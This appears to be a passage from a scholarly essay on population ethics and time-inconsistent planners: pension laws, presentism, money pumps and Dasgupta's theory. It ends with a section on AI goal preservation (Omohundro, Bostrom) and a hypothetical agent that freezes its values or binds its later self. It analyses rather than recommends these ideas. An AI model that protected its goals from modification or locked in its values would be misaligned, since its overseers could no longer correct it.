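where δ is less than 1 and β is greater than 1. (With present bias, β is less than 1.) The weight falls by a smaller proportion between this period and the next than it does between any two later periods. When the next period arrives, the government then in power applies the same sequence from its own date, and so it is more willing to save than its predecessor wanted. Many economists simply assume a value for β, but here it follows from how each government divides consumption between the old and the young.

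### A pension law that lowers growth

Suppose a government can pass a lasting law that sets how the old and young share consumption. The shares must be the same in every period, including the present one. Later governments remain free to decide how much to invest.

According to Proposition 1, if extra consumption loses its value faster than it does with logarithmic welfare, the government will legislate a larger share for the old than any government would give them without being required to, even though this lowers growth. The function −1/c meets this condition, but the square root does not. With logarithmic welfare, the paper's growth equation doesn't depend on the shares, so a pension law would leave growth unchanged.

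The law works because each government now expects its young to receive a decent share when they are old, so it has less need to build up capital for them. In the example, the best law raises the share of the old from 50% to about 58%, and growth falls from 50% to about 40% per generation.

| Consumption | Today's old | Today's young, now | Today's young, when old | Next generation, when young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
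| No commitment | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| Pension law | 2.65 | 1.95 | 3.70 | 2.73 |
| Full control of the next period | 2.49 | 2.49 | 6.10 | 0 |

The government would give up about 2% of its resources to have the pension law, and about 18% to have full control. The law improves the government's score by only about an eighth as much as full control would. It changes how later governments share consumption but not whom they count, so they continue to feed and invest for people the first government ignores. The law still leaves those people poorer, because after ten generations the economy has only half the capital it would otherwise have had.

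Today's young also lose slightly in this example. They give up 0.30 units now and gain 0.33 in old age, when they are richer and a unit matters less to them. Today's old gain more than the young lose, so the government is satisfied.

Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that no later government would support replacing the law with a different permanent one, even though the law has made later governments poorer. Repealing it can't undo past underinvestment. Each new government faces the same choice as the one that passed the law, only with a different amount of capital, and the best shares don't depend on that amount.

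The law's permanence matters because each government would like to suspend it for its own period and have it apply again afterwards. In the example, the government would then give the old and the young equal amounts today, while today's young could still expect a larger share in old age. This exception would be worth nearly another 2% of the government's resources. The law therefore needs protection, and Gonzalez and colleagues mention two kinds that other economists have proposed, a high cost of changing the law and the threat that the whole system will collapse if any government breaks it. A frozen agent needs neither, because it has no wish to make an exception.

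The model could explain why so many countries have pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay directly for today's retirees. But it is a theoretical result about governments with this aim, and the existence of pensions is only weak evidence that real governments have it, because other theories also predict pensions. Grossman and Helpman explained pensions in 1998 by politicians' bias towards the old, and others have explained them by children's concern for their parents.

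### When people care about their parents and children

Family affection doesn't remove the conflict between these governments, just as Ann's concern for Ben was usually not enough to remove the updating agent's.

The 2015 draft considers parents who care about their children, and through them about all later descendants, while children don't care about their parents. In the limiting case where parents value their children's welfare as much as their own, and a is 1, the government gives the young twice the weight of the old, through the same double counting that favoured Ben.

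In the next period, however, today's young will be old. They care equally about themselves and their future children, and their parents also care equally about both. The government therefore wants its successor to treat old and young alike, but the successor will follow the same formula and give the young twice the weight of the old. Gonzalez and colleagues trace this conflict to children who don't care enough about their parents, and more generous parents can't remove it.

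In the 2017 revision, a person's utility includes both μ times their parents' utility and λ times their children's. The sum of μ and λ must be less than 1, since otherwise concern for very distant relatives would never fade. Concern also feeds back, because I care about my parents, who care about me, and so on. With μ = 0.15 and λ = 0.6, for example, once this feedback is included, a young person gives their parents' present consumption one sixth of the weight of their own. Each step towards later generations multiplies the weight by two thirds.

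If the young and old again have equal political weight, the government gives today's old 0.7 times the weight it gives today's young. In every later period, it would like the old to get 1.5 times the weight of the young, because the old of any future period are one generation closer to people living now. Each successor will instead choose 0.7 in its own period.

The condition ab = 1 from Ann and Ben's case fails here, since the two combined weights, one sixth and two thirds, multiply to one ninth. No permissible values of μ and λ can satisfy the condition, because concern must fade with distance. Only a government that gave the young no political weight would be consistent. Gonzalez and colleagues show that governments still pass the pension law under the same condition on welfare, even though people care about their descendants and know the law will hurt them.

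However, the direction of the bias depends on the assumptions. In *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, Galperti and Strulovici (2017) study generations that don't overlap and that care directly about all later ones. Grandparents then care about their grandchildren both directly and through their own children. The children act only on their own direct concern, so they do too little for the grandchildren by the grandparents' standard. This leads to present bias, and later generations save less than earlier ones want.

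### Counting the unborn on a different scale

A planner that counts future generations as well as everyone living now can also be inconsistent. Calvo and Obstfeld (1985), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, describe one that revises its plans once future generations are born, because it measures their welfare differently from that of people already alive.

The difficulty comes from people's impatience about their own lives. Suppose that everyone gives each period of life half the weight of the one before. A planner at date 0 has to decide how much of date 2's goods to promise to Flora, who was born one period ago, and how much to Gus, who will be born at date 1. A natural way to measure Flora's future welfare is from today. Date 2 is two periods away, so her consumption then gets a weight of 1/4. Because Gus isn't alive yet, the planner measures his welfare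 from birth. He will be one period old at date 2, so his consumption then gets a weight of 1/2.

At date 1 the planner reconsiders. Date 2 is now one period away for both of them, and each has a weight of 1/2. The planner had intended to favour Gus, but now that he is alive it wants to treat the two equally, even though nothing has happened except that a period has passed.

Calvo and Obstfeld solve this by measuring everyone's welfare from birth, including that of people who are already old. Flora's consumption at date 2, when she is three periods old, then always has a weight of 1/8, and Gus's always has a weight of 1/2.

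| Weight on consumption at date 2 | Flora, judged at date 0 | Gus, judged at date 0 | Flora, judged at date 1 | Gus, judged at date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living measured from today, unborn from birth | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everyone measured from birth | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

A short decomposition proves that this works in general. Let W(0) be the planner's total at date 0 when it discounts each person's utility to their date of birth, and let W(T) be the total for consumption from a later date T onwards. Then

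W(0) = W(T) + R₁ + R₂.

R₁ is the utility that people born between dates 0 and T enjoy before T. R₂ is the utility that people already alive at date 0 enjoy between 0 and T. Both are fixed by the time T arrives. If the original plan did not also maximise W(T) with the capital available at T, the planner could have improved the part after T without changing anything before it, so the plan would not have been the best one at date 0. A planner that reconsiders at T therefore has no reason to change the plan.

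The natural measure has no such decomposition. Let V(0) and V(1) be its totals at dates 0 and 1. The weight of Flora's consumption at date 2 rises from 1/4 to 1/2 between those dates, so

V(0) = V(1) + settled terms − 1/4 × (Flora's utility from consumption at date 2).

At date 1, the planner can still change the last term. Giving Flora more would raise V(1), although it would have lowered V(0) by taking too much from Gus.

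Calvo and Obstfeld admit that discounting living people's welfare back to their births may seem unnatural when the planner cares about what happens to them from now on. It also looks harsh on Flora, who gets a quarter of Gus's weight merely because she is older. The planner can correct this by giving earlier generations more weight. If it halves the weight with each later date of birth, Flora's generation gets four times the weight of Gus's. This offsets the discounting, so the two count equally at date 2 and still do whenever the planner reconsiders.

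Paul Samuelson had earlier described a planner that made nearly the reverse of the updating agent's mistake. It added up the lifetime utilities of everyone born from the planning date onwards and left out the old people already alive. When it planned again a period later, the people who had been young were now old and no longer counted, so it would give them nothing, although it had planned to support them. Samuelson avoided the problem by requiring the planner to treat the consumption of the old as already fixed.

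Measuring each person's welfare from birth would not make the updating agent consistent, because the agent would still give Ben no weight before he is born. Calvo and Obstfeld's method works because their planner already counts the unborn.

Calvo and Obstfeld (1988), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes*, separate this problem from another source of inconsistency, a shortage of policy tools. A government with stable aims and a fixed list of people who count may still want to revise its tax plans if, for example, it has to charge everyone alive on a given date the same tax.

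### When no planner can bind the next

Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, study a planner who keeps a time-inconsistent aim and has no means of commitment. They remark that a planner's favourite plan can go ahead only if that planner's point of view has a privileged status and the planner has the power to fix policy for all later times. An updating agent that freezes its list at T₀ gives its own point of view this status.

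Time is continuous in Ekeland and Lazrak's model, so no planner has an immediate successor, because there is always another planner between any two. They deal with this by letting each planner control policy for a very short interval and then shrinking the interval towards zero. A rule that sets consumption according to the capital stock is an equilibrium if the present planner can do no better than follow it, given that all later planners will.

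They apply this to a planner that measures the welfare of the living from today and that of the unborn from birth. Unlike Calvo and Obstfeld's natural measure, theirs treats all living people as if they had just been born. Their planner is more patient than the people it serves. Suppose people discount their own future at 3% a year, the planner discounts later generations at 1%, and 2% of people die each year. By their formula, the planner discounts total consumption at 3% a year at first, and the rate falls towards 1% in the distant future. This planner is present-biased, unlike Gonzalez and colleagues' governments, which count only the living. If it discounted generations at 3%, the same rate as individuals, its plans would be consistent.

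Ekeland and Lazrak prove that, with unequal rates, the economy can settle at any level of capital within a certain range, and that each level has an equilibrium rule leading to it from nearby. With the same figures, the return on an extra unit of capital could settle anywhere between about 1.7% and 3% a year. Two economies with identical people, technology and planners could therefore end up with different amounts of capital, because the planners in one expect different things of their successors than the planners in the other. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with the two-step horizon had a similar problem.

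Ekeland and Lazrak find that if the planners can revise their shared expectations in small steps, the planners will move to the equilibrium with the most capital, where the return is about 1.7%. Gonzalez and colleagues avoid the problem of multiple equilibria by choosing the one that approximates an economy with a very distant final period. Their predictions about growth depend partly on that choice.

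### A borrowing rule without a penalty

*The Political Economy of Non-Compliance with the Golden Rule of Public Finance* (Uchida and Ono, 2026) models governments that can ignore a rule their predecessors left them. People in the model pass through youth, middle age and old age. Each government maximises a weighted sum of the utilities of the middle-aged and the old. The young are alive but mostly can't vote, so it ignores them, along with everyone not yet born. Later governments count the young once they reach middle age.

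The golden rule allows a government to run a deficit only to pay for public investment. Governments face no penalty for breaking the rule, and in Uchida and Ono's model they break it. Uchida and Ono set the model's parameters to match averages for Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom from 2002 to 2007. Deficits were then about 1.2 to 1.3 times public investment, above the rule's limit of 1. The match to these figures isn't independent evidence for the model, because they used both deficits and investment to choose its parameters. A planner that cared about all current and future generations would keep to the rule.

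Gonzalez and colleagues assume that a government can replace the pension law only with another permanent law, so later governments keep it. Uchida and Ono instead let each government decide how far to comply with the borrowing rule in its own period, and each chooses to borrow more than the rule allows. An updating agent that only wrote down a promise to keep serving today's people would be like the governments in Uchida and Ono's model, because its later self would serve whoever was alive then, despite the promise.

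Uchida and Ono suggest giving the young a vote, which would make governments pay more attention to people with longer to live. They expect less from giving parents extra votes for their children, because in their model the middle-aged gain most from borrowing. If the young could vote, governments would start counting people one stage of life earlier, but each government would still leave out the unborn, and its successor would add them.

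### What changes when there is only one agent

The mathematics is much the same whether the decision-makers are successive governments or one machine at different dates. The updating agent has no reason to share the later decision-maker's aims just because that decision-maker is called "itself".

Unlike the updating agent, a government can't change what its successor wants, though it can change the successor's options or the consequences of breaking a law.

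The models also take births as given. In Gonzalez and colleagues' economy, a generation of the same size arrives every period whatever the government does. If the government in the example could prevent the next generation from being born, it would get the same result as with full control, so it would give up as much as 18% of its resources to do so. Capital alone produces all the output in that economy, so the newcomers' work isn't needed. In Uchida and Ono's model, output also depends on the labour of the middle-aged, and a government that prevented births would eventually leave the old with no one to work for them. The updating agent would similarly have less reason to prevent births if the people it counts were going to need the newcomers' work.

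## Other rules about who counts

A government or machine that counts only the living gets into trouble because each birth adds someone to its list. Philosophers have other ways of leaving some possible people out, and most of them don't draw the line at birth. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, sorts such views by whom they treat as "extra", meaning that the person's welfare counts for less than other people's or for nothing. He takes the names from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Including the total view and one that is not on Beckstead's list, the main rules are:

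- **Presentism** counts the people who exist at the time of decision.
- **Actualism** counts the people who will in fact exist, including those not yet born.
- **Necessitarianism** counts the people who will exist whatever the agent chooses.
- **Harm-minimising views** count shortfalls. A person suffers harm to the extent that their welfare is lower than it could have been, and the best option is the one with the least harm in total. Someone who never exists suffers none.
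- **The total view** counts everyone who ever exists.

The updating agent follows presentism, and Dai's original function U represents the total view. The classical utilitarians may have held something like actualism. According to Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026), they applied "each to count for one" to the current population and the children who would actually be born.

### Ann and Ben under each rule

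In the original example, Ben is born whatever the agent does, so only presentism fails to count him in period 0. Under the other four rules, the agent gives Ann 33.3 units in each period and saves 33.3 for Ben. It still approves of this plan when Ben is born, so it gains nothing by freezing its list of who counts.

The most welfare Ann could have is 14.14, and the most Ben could have is 10. If they actually get A and B, the total harm on the harm-minimising view is (14.14 − A) + (10 − B), so the agent minimises harm by making A + B as large as possible.

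The rules come apart if the agent can prevent Ben's birth.

| Rule | What the agent does if Ben's birth is certain | What it does if it can prevent the birth | What can change its ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Freezes its list | Freezes its list or prevents the birth | The passing of time |
| Actualism | Shares with Ben | Shares with Ben or prevents the birth | News about who will exist |
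| Necessitarianism | Shares with Ben | Freezes its list or prevents the birth | A change in whose existence depends on its choice |
| Harm-minimising | Shares with Ben | Prevents the birth | A change in the available options |
| Total view | Shares with Ben | Lets him be born and shares | Nothing, as far as who counts is concerned |

An actualist agent that is going to let Ben be born counts him, so sharing scores 17.32, against 14.14 without him. If it is going to prevent his birth, it counts only Ann, who gets 14.14 without him and 11.55 if they share. Whichever choice the agent makes will therefore look right to it. This is awkward, but it doesn't set the agent against its later self, because an agent that lets Ben be born already expected his birth. If Ben is born unexpectedly, the agent will correct its list of who counts, as it would any other mistaken belief. It has no reason to block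 the correction, since it was always trying to serve whoever would actually exist.

A necessitarian agent that can prevent Ben's birth ignores him until he is born. He then counts in full, because the agent can no longer prevent his existence. The agent foresees this and has the same motive to freeze as a presentist. elliottthornley, a commenter on a 2022 post about such views, noted that necessitarianism usually looks a lot like presentism, because one could probably do something to prevent any given future person from existing. The commenter gave an exception in which the last creature on Earth is dying and can either wreck the planet or leave it pristine. An alien whose birth the creature can't prevent will soon be born far away and travel here. A necessitarian has a reason to spare the Earth for the alien, but a presentist doesn't. A machine powerful enough to prevent almost any birth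 would face few such cases, so if it were necessitarian, it would count hardly anyone who wasn't already alive.

The harm-minimising agent prefers that Ben not be born, because without him Ann can have her maximum and nobody is harmed. If he is born, the total harm is at least 6.82. But the agent then doesn't want to exclude him, because freezing would leave him 10 short of what he could have had.

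It can still disagree with its later self when good options disappear. Suppose that Ann would gain 1 if a third person, Cara, were born. Cara's welfare would be 5, or 10 if the agent started a fund for her today, which would reduce Ann's welfare by 3. Today the total harm is 1 if Cara is never born, 3 if she is born with the fund and 5 if she is born without it, so the agent decides not to create her. By tomorrow it is too late to start the fund. Creating Cara would then harm nobody, while not creating her would harm Ann by 1, so the later agent would create her. Today's agent would want to prevent this, either by binding the later agent or by making it remember that Cara could have had 10.

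### A loss of 98 cents

People who haven't studied the subject often have a looser view, with the slogan "making people happy, not making happy people". If Alice is going to exist, it is good to make her life better, but it is neutral whether she exists at all. Shah (2022), in *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, argues that this leads to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together produce a sure loss. He compares three worlds that differ only in Alice's life:

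- World 1: Alice never exists.
- World 2: Alice will exist and be slightly happy.
- World 3: Alice will exist and be very happy.

Someone with this view starts in World 1 and accepts a cent to move to World 2, since adding Alice is neutral. They then pay a dollar to move to World 3, because that makes Alice much happier. Finally, they accept another cent to move back to World 1, because her existence is neutral. They end up in World 1 with 98 cents less than they started with.

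Giving possible people some weight may not help. Suppose a very happy Alice is worth 2 units, but only 0.2 units when the question is whether she should exist. The person moves to World 2 for nothing, pays 1 unit to make Alice very happy, and then accepts 0.5 units to return to World 1, for a total loss of half a unit.

Under the slogan, Alice counts as extra whenever she exists in only one of the two worlds being compared. Beckstead calls this rule comparativism. With the cents included, it ranks World 2 above World 1, World 3 above World 2 and World 1 above World 3. Broome, in *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996), treats it as a matter of logic that betterness can't be circular. No utility function can represent a circular ranking, so Wei Dai's argument doesn't apply to an agent that has one. The agent could make all three trades in one afternoon, years before Alice's birth, so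 time doesn't cause its trouble either.

elliottthornley replied that each of the four restricted views avoids the pump. Presentists refuse to pay the dollar, because Alice doesn't exist yet. Necessitarians refuse too, because her existence depends on their choice. Actualists may turn down the return to World 1, because if they do, Alice will exist and her welfare matters. Harm minimisers refuse the first cent, because in World 2 Alice is worse off than she could have been.

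Shah largely agreed, but said he was writing about the intuitions people typically have. He had described all four views except actualism to someone new to the subject, who found all three ridiculous. elliottthornley answered that the pump should then move people to a restricted view without the circle, and that they would need other arguments to give up such views altogether.

One such argument, from Tomi Francis, compares three populations. The first has a hundred people. In the second, the same hundred are better off, and ten billion more people have happy lives. In the third, the hundred are slightly worse off than in the second, and so only as well off as in the first, but the ten billion are much better off. If the second is better than the first, and the third is better than the second, then the third is better than the first, even though the only difference between them is the added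 happy people.

A presentist can reject the second comparison before the ten billion are born, because only the hundred count then and they would lose by it, but has to accept it after the births. A presentist who foresaw this would try to stop at the second population by binding the later decision-maker to keep the ten billion poor.

### After Alice is born

In Shah's version, Alice doesn't exist when the trades take place. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, asked what happens if someone offers the second trade after her birth. Presentists and necessitarians who took the first cent will then pay the dollar, because Alice now counts. They will refuse the third trade, which, if it is possible at all, would mean killing her. They end up in World 3, 99 cents poorer. By the standard they had before Alice was born, this is worse than World 1, so MichaelStJules thought they should refuse the first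 trade if they foresaw the second.

Refusing the cent is a mild form of commitment. If the presentists could bind themselves for less than a cent, they would accept the first trade and make sure nobody ever paid the dollar. If Alice were going to be born whatever they did, they would pay up to a dollar to stop their later selves from spending a dollar on her, and Ann's agent is in the same position.

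In a 2024 comment, Ben Millwood found this unreasonable in an ethical system because its verdict changes merely as time passes. Someone considering the second trade while Alice's mother was in labour might have to call the hospital to find out whether it was a good idea yet. Someone who had paid the dollar ten years ago would have made a mistake if Alice were now 8, but not if she were 12. He also objected that such a system leads people to obstruct their own later choices. He admitted that he had little argument beyond incredulity.

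MichaelStJules answered that, in Millwood's example, only presentists have the first problem. Necessitarians have a similar problem before conception, but they then learn who the child is. A necessitarian could also avoid the problem by treating whichever child is born as the same person for comparison.

He was less troubled by the second complaint. He imagined wanting a child but not the work of being a good parent. He could have no child, have one and be a mediocre parent, or have one and work hard at being a good parent. Mediocre parenting would be better for him than having no child, and the child would have a life worth living. But once there was a child, good parenting would be better overall, and it would leave him worse off than if he had stayed childless. So he would choose to have no child, even though this frustrates his preference for being a mediocre parent over having no child.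 No child would exist to complain, and he thought the decision was "entirely my own business".

That seems a good answer if the agent commits only to not creating anyone. It doesn't justify freezing the list in Ann's world. Ben exists there whatever the agent does, and freezing the list takes away everything an updating agent would have given him. He does have grounds for complaint, so the decision concerns him as well as the agent and Ann.

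### Deciding like potential parents

The economist Partha Dasgupta built a theory, generation-relative utilitarianism, around the change that causes problems for presentists. Under this theory, people should decide about population as potential parents would, giving less weight to the welfare of children they might have than to their own or their existing children's. Such parents also know in advance that they will want to share equally with any child who is born. In Dasgupta's *Birth and Death*, the theory leads to a smaller population and a higher standard of living than the total view does.

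Let w be Ben's weight before birth, somewhere between 0 and 1. In period 0 the agent weighs Ann to Ben as 1 to w, and in period 1 as 1 to 1. The two versions disagree unless w is 1, so this agent has a reason to freeze its weights, though a weaker one than a presentist. If Ben's birth is certain, the best score by the period-0 weights is

10 × √(2 + w²) with frozen weights, and

10 × √(1 + (1 + w)²/2) with updating ones.

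If w is 0.5, these come to 15 and 14.58, and the agent would give up about 5.6 of its 100 units to freeze, compared with 25 for the presentist.

The agent may also create Ben only if it can first bind its later self to give him less than an equal share. Suppose that w is 0.3 and the agent can prevent his birth, which would give a score of 14.14, all of it from Ann. If it creates him and its later self shares equally, the score is 13.58, so it prevents the birth. If it can hold its later self to the period-0 weights, Ben gets only 4.3 units and the score is 14.46, so it creates him.

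In *Birth and Death*, Dasgupta's potential parents expect to share equally with their child, which suggests a solution. They can first rule out any plan that depends on treating the child as less than an equal, then compare the plans that remain. *Repugnance and replacement*, an online discussion that cites Dasgupta for a similar view, recommends the same order. It first rules out creating extra people and leaving them badly off, because everyone would later judge that too selfish. The original people may then choose to create no one, since "the extra people won't be around to have any claims".

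The procedure can leave the people who follow it much worse off. Suppose one person can live alone with a welfare of 4. If she creates 99 others, either she has 200 and they have 1 each, for a total of 299, or all hundred have 3 each, for a total of 300. The first step rules out the unequal option because the same hundred people would have a higher total if they shared equally. She then prefers 4 to 3 and stays alone, so she gives up 196 units of welfare for the sake of fairness to people who never exist.

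It is also hard to find a good value for w. Beckstead uses Derek Parfit's case of two medical programmes, one that treats pregnant women and another that advises women to delay conception for two months. Each would result in a thousand fewer children with a certain handicap. The programmes seem equally good, but the second changes which children exist, so any discount on possible people makes it look worse. This suggests a w close to 1. But Beckstead also imagines a philanthropist who can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten extra children, and most people's intuitions about this case suggest a low w. He thinks a middling weight gives implausible answers in both cases.

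Some critics called Dasgupta's theory incoherent because it doesn't produce a single ranking of states of affairs. Dasgupta replied that this would be a fault only if one had to evaluate the world "from nowhere", whereas on his theory it matters which state one is judging from. Dasgupta (1988), in *Lives and well-being*, had already argued that we shouldn't expect one overall ethical ranking when we can choose the size of future generations. If he is right, a correct theory would predict the disagreement between the period-0 agent and the period-1 agent, but that gives the earlier agent no special right to settle it. *Birth and Death* also concludes that each generation is a trustee of the capital it inherits, which fits badly with a machine that reserves everything for the people who were alive when it fixed its list.

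### What consistency over time requires

In *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002) compare a timeless ranking of whole histories with evaluations made period by period. They prove that, given some basic assumptions, the two can be consistent only if the underlying principle is geometric, classical and generalised utilitarian. "Geometric" means that any discounting changes the weights by a constant factor from one date to the next. "Classical" means that adding a life makes the world better whenever that life is worth living. "Generalised" means that the principle may transform each person's utility before adding it up, for example to favour the worse off.

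Every such principle implies Parfit's repugnant conclusion, which is that for any population, however large and happy, a sufficiently larger one whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. The same result holds if each period's evaluation may consider the present and future but not the past.

A simple case suggests why ignoring the past is so restrictive. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, one can require a life to reach some critical level before adding it counts as an improvement. If the level is c, the value of a history is

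the sum of g(uᵢ) − g(c) over everyone who ever lives,

where uᵢ is person i's lifetime utility and g is the transformation. Let c be 20, and let g leave utilities as they are. A woman who has already had a utility of 30 could live on and gain another 10. A new person could have a whole life worth 10. The first option adds 10 to the total and the second subtracts 10. An evaluator who looks only at present and future utilities sees 10 in both cases and can't treat them differently.

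Dropping the critical level solves this, but it brings back the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson find that unacceptable in *Temporal Consistency* (2013), so they give up both consistency requirements and let history matter. Their *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995) characterises the critical-level sum, which can ignore how well dead people's lives went if those lives are the same in all the options, but still distinguishes a person partway through life from a new one.

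An agent with this rule would have no reason to rewrite its values, because its ranking of whole histories never changes as long as it remembers the past. Like the total view, this rule keeps an agent in agreement with its later self. An updating agent can't solve its problem by remembering more, because the number it gives Ben changes at his birth even if it has a perfect record of everything before that.

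Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights*, reached classical utilitarianism by a related argument. He required norms to be dynamically consistent across decision trees whose outcomes include population size. He also assumed a form of ethical liberalism, the irrelevance of distant ancestors, and a weak continuity condition. Hammond thought the best way to avoid the repugnant conclusion was to recognise that potential parents have a legitimate interest in the size of their families.

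### Judging the frozen list

Wei Dai objected that the frozen agent's T₀ is arbitrary. An argument against weighting people by date of birth, from Blackorby and colleagues' *Intertemporal Social Evaluation* (2005), makes this objection more precise. If the same welfare has a different value depending on when a person is born, moving a birth to the favoured date can count as an improvement even if that person ends up slightly worse off and nobody gains.

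A frozen list is an extreme case of such a rule. Suppose Ben could be born an hour before T₀ and have a welfare of 1, or an hour after it and have a welfare of 100, with everyone else equally well off either way. The frozen agent's standard ranks the first future higher, although that future is worse for Ben, the only person affected. The argument also counts against giving later generations less weight, one of the adjustments Calvo and Obstfeld's planner could make when it discounted everyone's welfare to birth.

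wedrifid, who accepted the frozen outcome, wouldn't have been moved by this. His moral philosophy was that the universe should be made to maximise his own utility, with altruism and cooperation coming in from there. A critic said that this sounded arbitrary as soon as one replaced "my" with a name, and asked why the name shouldn't be amcknight's. The answer was another question: "Is there some reason why moral philosophy can't be arbitrary?" For someone who holds this view, Dai's objection has no force. But then the case for the frozen list is that it suits the people on it, and someone born later has no reason to accept that.

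Some versions of the frozen agent would treat Ben less harshly. On what Beckstead calls asymmetric views, a person whose life would not be worth living is never extra. A frozen agent with that exception would still prevent Ben from having a life worse than nothing, but it would do nothing to improve his life beyond that. It would also count every miserable future life and none of the happy ones, so once the people on its list were gone, it would prefer an empty planet to a civilisation in which all but a few people flourished. Beckstead considers such verdicts about extinction the least plausible implications of asymmetric views.

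Another commenter defended the list by arguing that the right group to serve is the one the designers can easily trade with, and that people alive at the time are the easiest to trade with. The commenter thought there were ways to trade with the dead too.

Wei Dai hoped that a broader kind of bargain might solve the problem. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed judging policies as possible deals among everyone with a stake in them, an approach he calls dealism. As Dai described it, dealism tries to consider the preferences of past people, future people, and people who could exist but never will. That list would never change, so an agent using it would have no reason to freeze it. But Dai didn't think Hanson had worked out the details. An agent that adds up every logically possible utility function has to decide how much each one counts.

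Giving every possible utility function equal weight doesn't work. A commenter pointed out that each one has an exact opposite that cancels it, so every future scores zero and the agent has no reason to do anything. Dai replied that this was why he had asked. Someone else suggested breaking the tie by creating the kinds of creatures that existing creatures would like to exist, and then satisfying them. But that lets present people decide who will count, which is much the same problem as before.

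Dasgupta (1997), in *Population, consumption and resources*, raises a more basic difficulty for contract theories. Potential people, who may never exist, can't be parties to a contract, although he distinguishes them from future people, who will exist. Ben is a future person if his birth is certain, so a deal could include him, but he isn't there to negotiate at T₀, and the frozen machine won't need his cooperation afterwards. He has as strong a claim to a place in the deal as Ann if places depend on stakes, but none if they depend on bargaining power, in which case the deal looks much like the frozen list.

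### Does the incentive count against presentism?

An incentive to change one's values can't refute a moral view by itself, because outside pressure can create such an incentive under almost any view. If someone credibly threatened to torture a million people unless a utilitarian gave up utilitarianism, the utilitarian would have a strong utilitarian reason to give it up. Presentism is more vulnerable because ordinary births and the ability to look ahead are enough to create the incentive, without any threat.

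The lack of an incentive to change values doesn't count in a rule's favor, either. The frozen agent, an agent that cares only about Ann, and the agent that scores every future zero will never want to change their values. Every view in this area also has some drawback. Arrhenius proved that no way of ranking populations can satisfy a short list of conditions that all seem plausible. MichaelStJules noted that the proof also assumes that the ranking is complete, has no cycles, and compares two options the same way whatever other options are available. Someone might reasonably decide that disagreeing with one's later self is the least bad drawback.

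The incentive to freeze is more than a practical problem because it conflicts with the usual reason for being a presentist, which is that someone who doesn't exist can't be harmed. That is a good reason to think that Alice loses nothing if she is never conceived. It doesn't apply to Ben when his birth is certain, because he will be alive when the frozen agent gives him nothing. Presentism ignores his loss only because the agent made the decision before he was born. It would also ignore the victims of a bomb buried today and timed to explode in 120 years, even though burying the bomb requires no change of values. The incentive to freeze is therefore evidence against presentism, but the fault it reveals would exist even if self-modification were impossible.

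One can reject presentism on these grounds without accepting the total view. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, a post that argues against counting only those who exist at the time of an act, grants that improving future people's lives can be good even if creating more of them is not. When Ben's birth is certain, actualists, necessitarians and harm minimisers all agree that he should get his share.

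In the discussion under Shah's post, Lukas_Gloor suggested treating population ethics partly as a set of principles by which newly created people can hold their creators accountable. Shah preferred to see such principles as useful approximations to a calculation of consequences. If the principles are binding in their own right, a machine's makers may choose not to create Ben, but they must not create him after arranging for the machine to ignore him.

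Someone can accept Dasgupta's view that each generation judges from its own position and still see the incentive as a practical problem about how much power the earlier agent should have over the later one.

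## Other agents with reason to change their values

Most goal-seeking machines would have no reason to rewrite their goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any system able to improve itself would protect its utility function from modification. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that an agent does best by its own utility function if it keeps maximising that function. He imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Judged by its original values, the changed agent is worse than no agent at all.

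A change of goals also affects everything the machine does afterwards, so Omohundro expected such machines to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to spell out any goal their designers had left implicit in the code. An updating agent that did this would find the word "now" in its goal and have to decide whether to keep it.

### Exceptions to goal preservation

Omohundro allowed three exceptions, which all arise because a machine has to store its utility function somewhere in the physical world. First, the function may refer to itself. An agent whose utility is the length of time its stored function has the value zero should overwrite that function with zero. Second, the function may take up so much memory that the agent does better by deleting parts it never expects to use. (A frozen agent that counts only welfare could delete each person's entry when they died.) The third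 exception, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, involves other agents. A machine could make itself value revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this to a possible attacker, who might then leave it alone.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls an agent's tendency to preserve its goals "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to serve its present goals in the future if it still has them. This applies only to final goals, which the agent has for their own sake. It will change its intermediate goals whenever it learns something useful. Like Omohundro, Bostrom says an agent may change its final goals to save storage space, or because it has preferences about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. He adds that it may do so to make an impression on others who can perceive its goals, or because others have preferences about what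 its goals should be.

None of these exceptions covers the updating agent, whose ranking of futures changes even if nobody changes its program. Bostrom's closest example is a person who decides to have a child. They may not particularly value the future child yet, but they expect to value it for its own sake once it arrives. Bostrom suggests that the person may want to become someone who cares about another individual, or may want a role that involves this change. The updating agent in Ann's world wants neither. It foresees that it will care about Ben, and it judges this to be simply a loss by its period-0 standard.

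An agent makes a *preserving* change to its values to stop them from shifting on their own. It makes a *strategic* change when other agents respond to its values and different values would lead to a better result, as judged by its present values. Changes made to save storage, or because the agent has preferences about its own goals, fit neither description.

### Selfish values that narrow

Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes another agent with a reason to make a preserving change. People seem to care about themselves more than about others, but nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves that their values could refer to. One possible explanation is that people work like an agent that begins by caring about everyone. Each time this agent observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, so after enough observations it cares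 only about itself.

A commenter gave the example of a selfish agent that is about to split into two copies. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the split, the agent wants that copy to choose the two units, because both copies will be its future selves. But the copy will take the one unit. The agent therefore has a reason to change its values before it splits.

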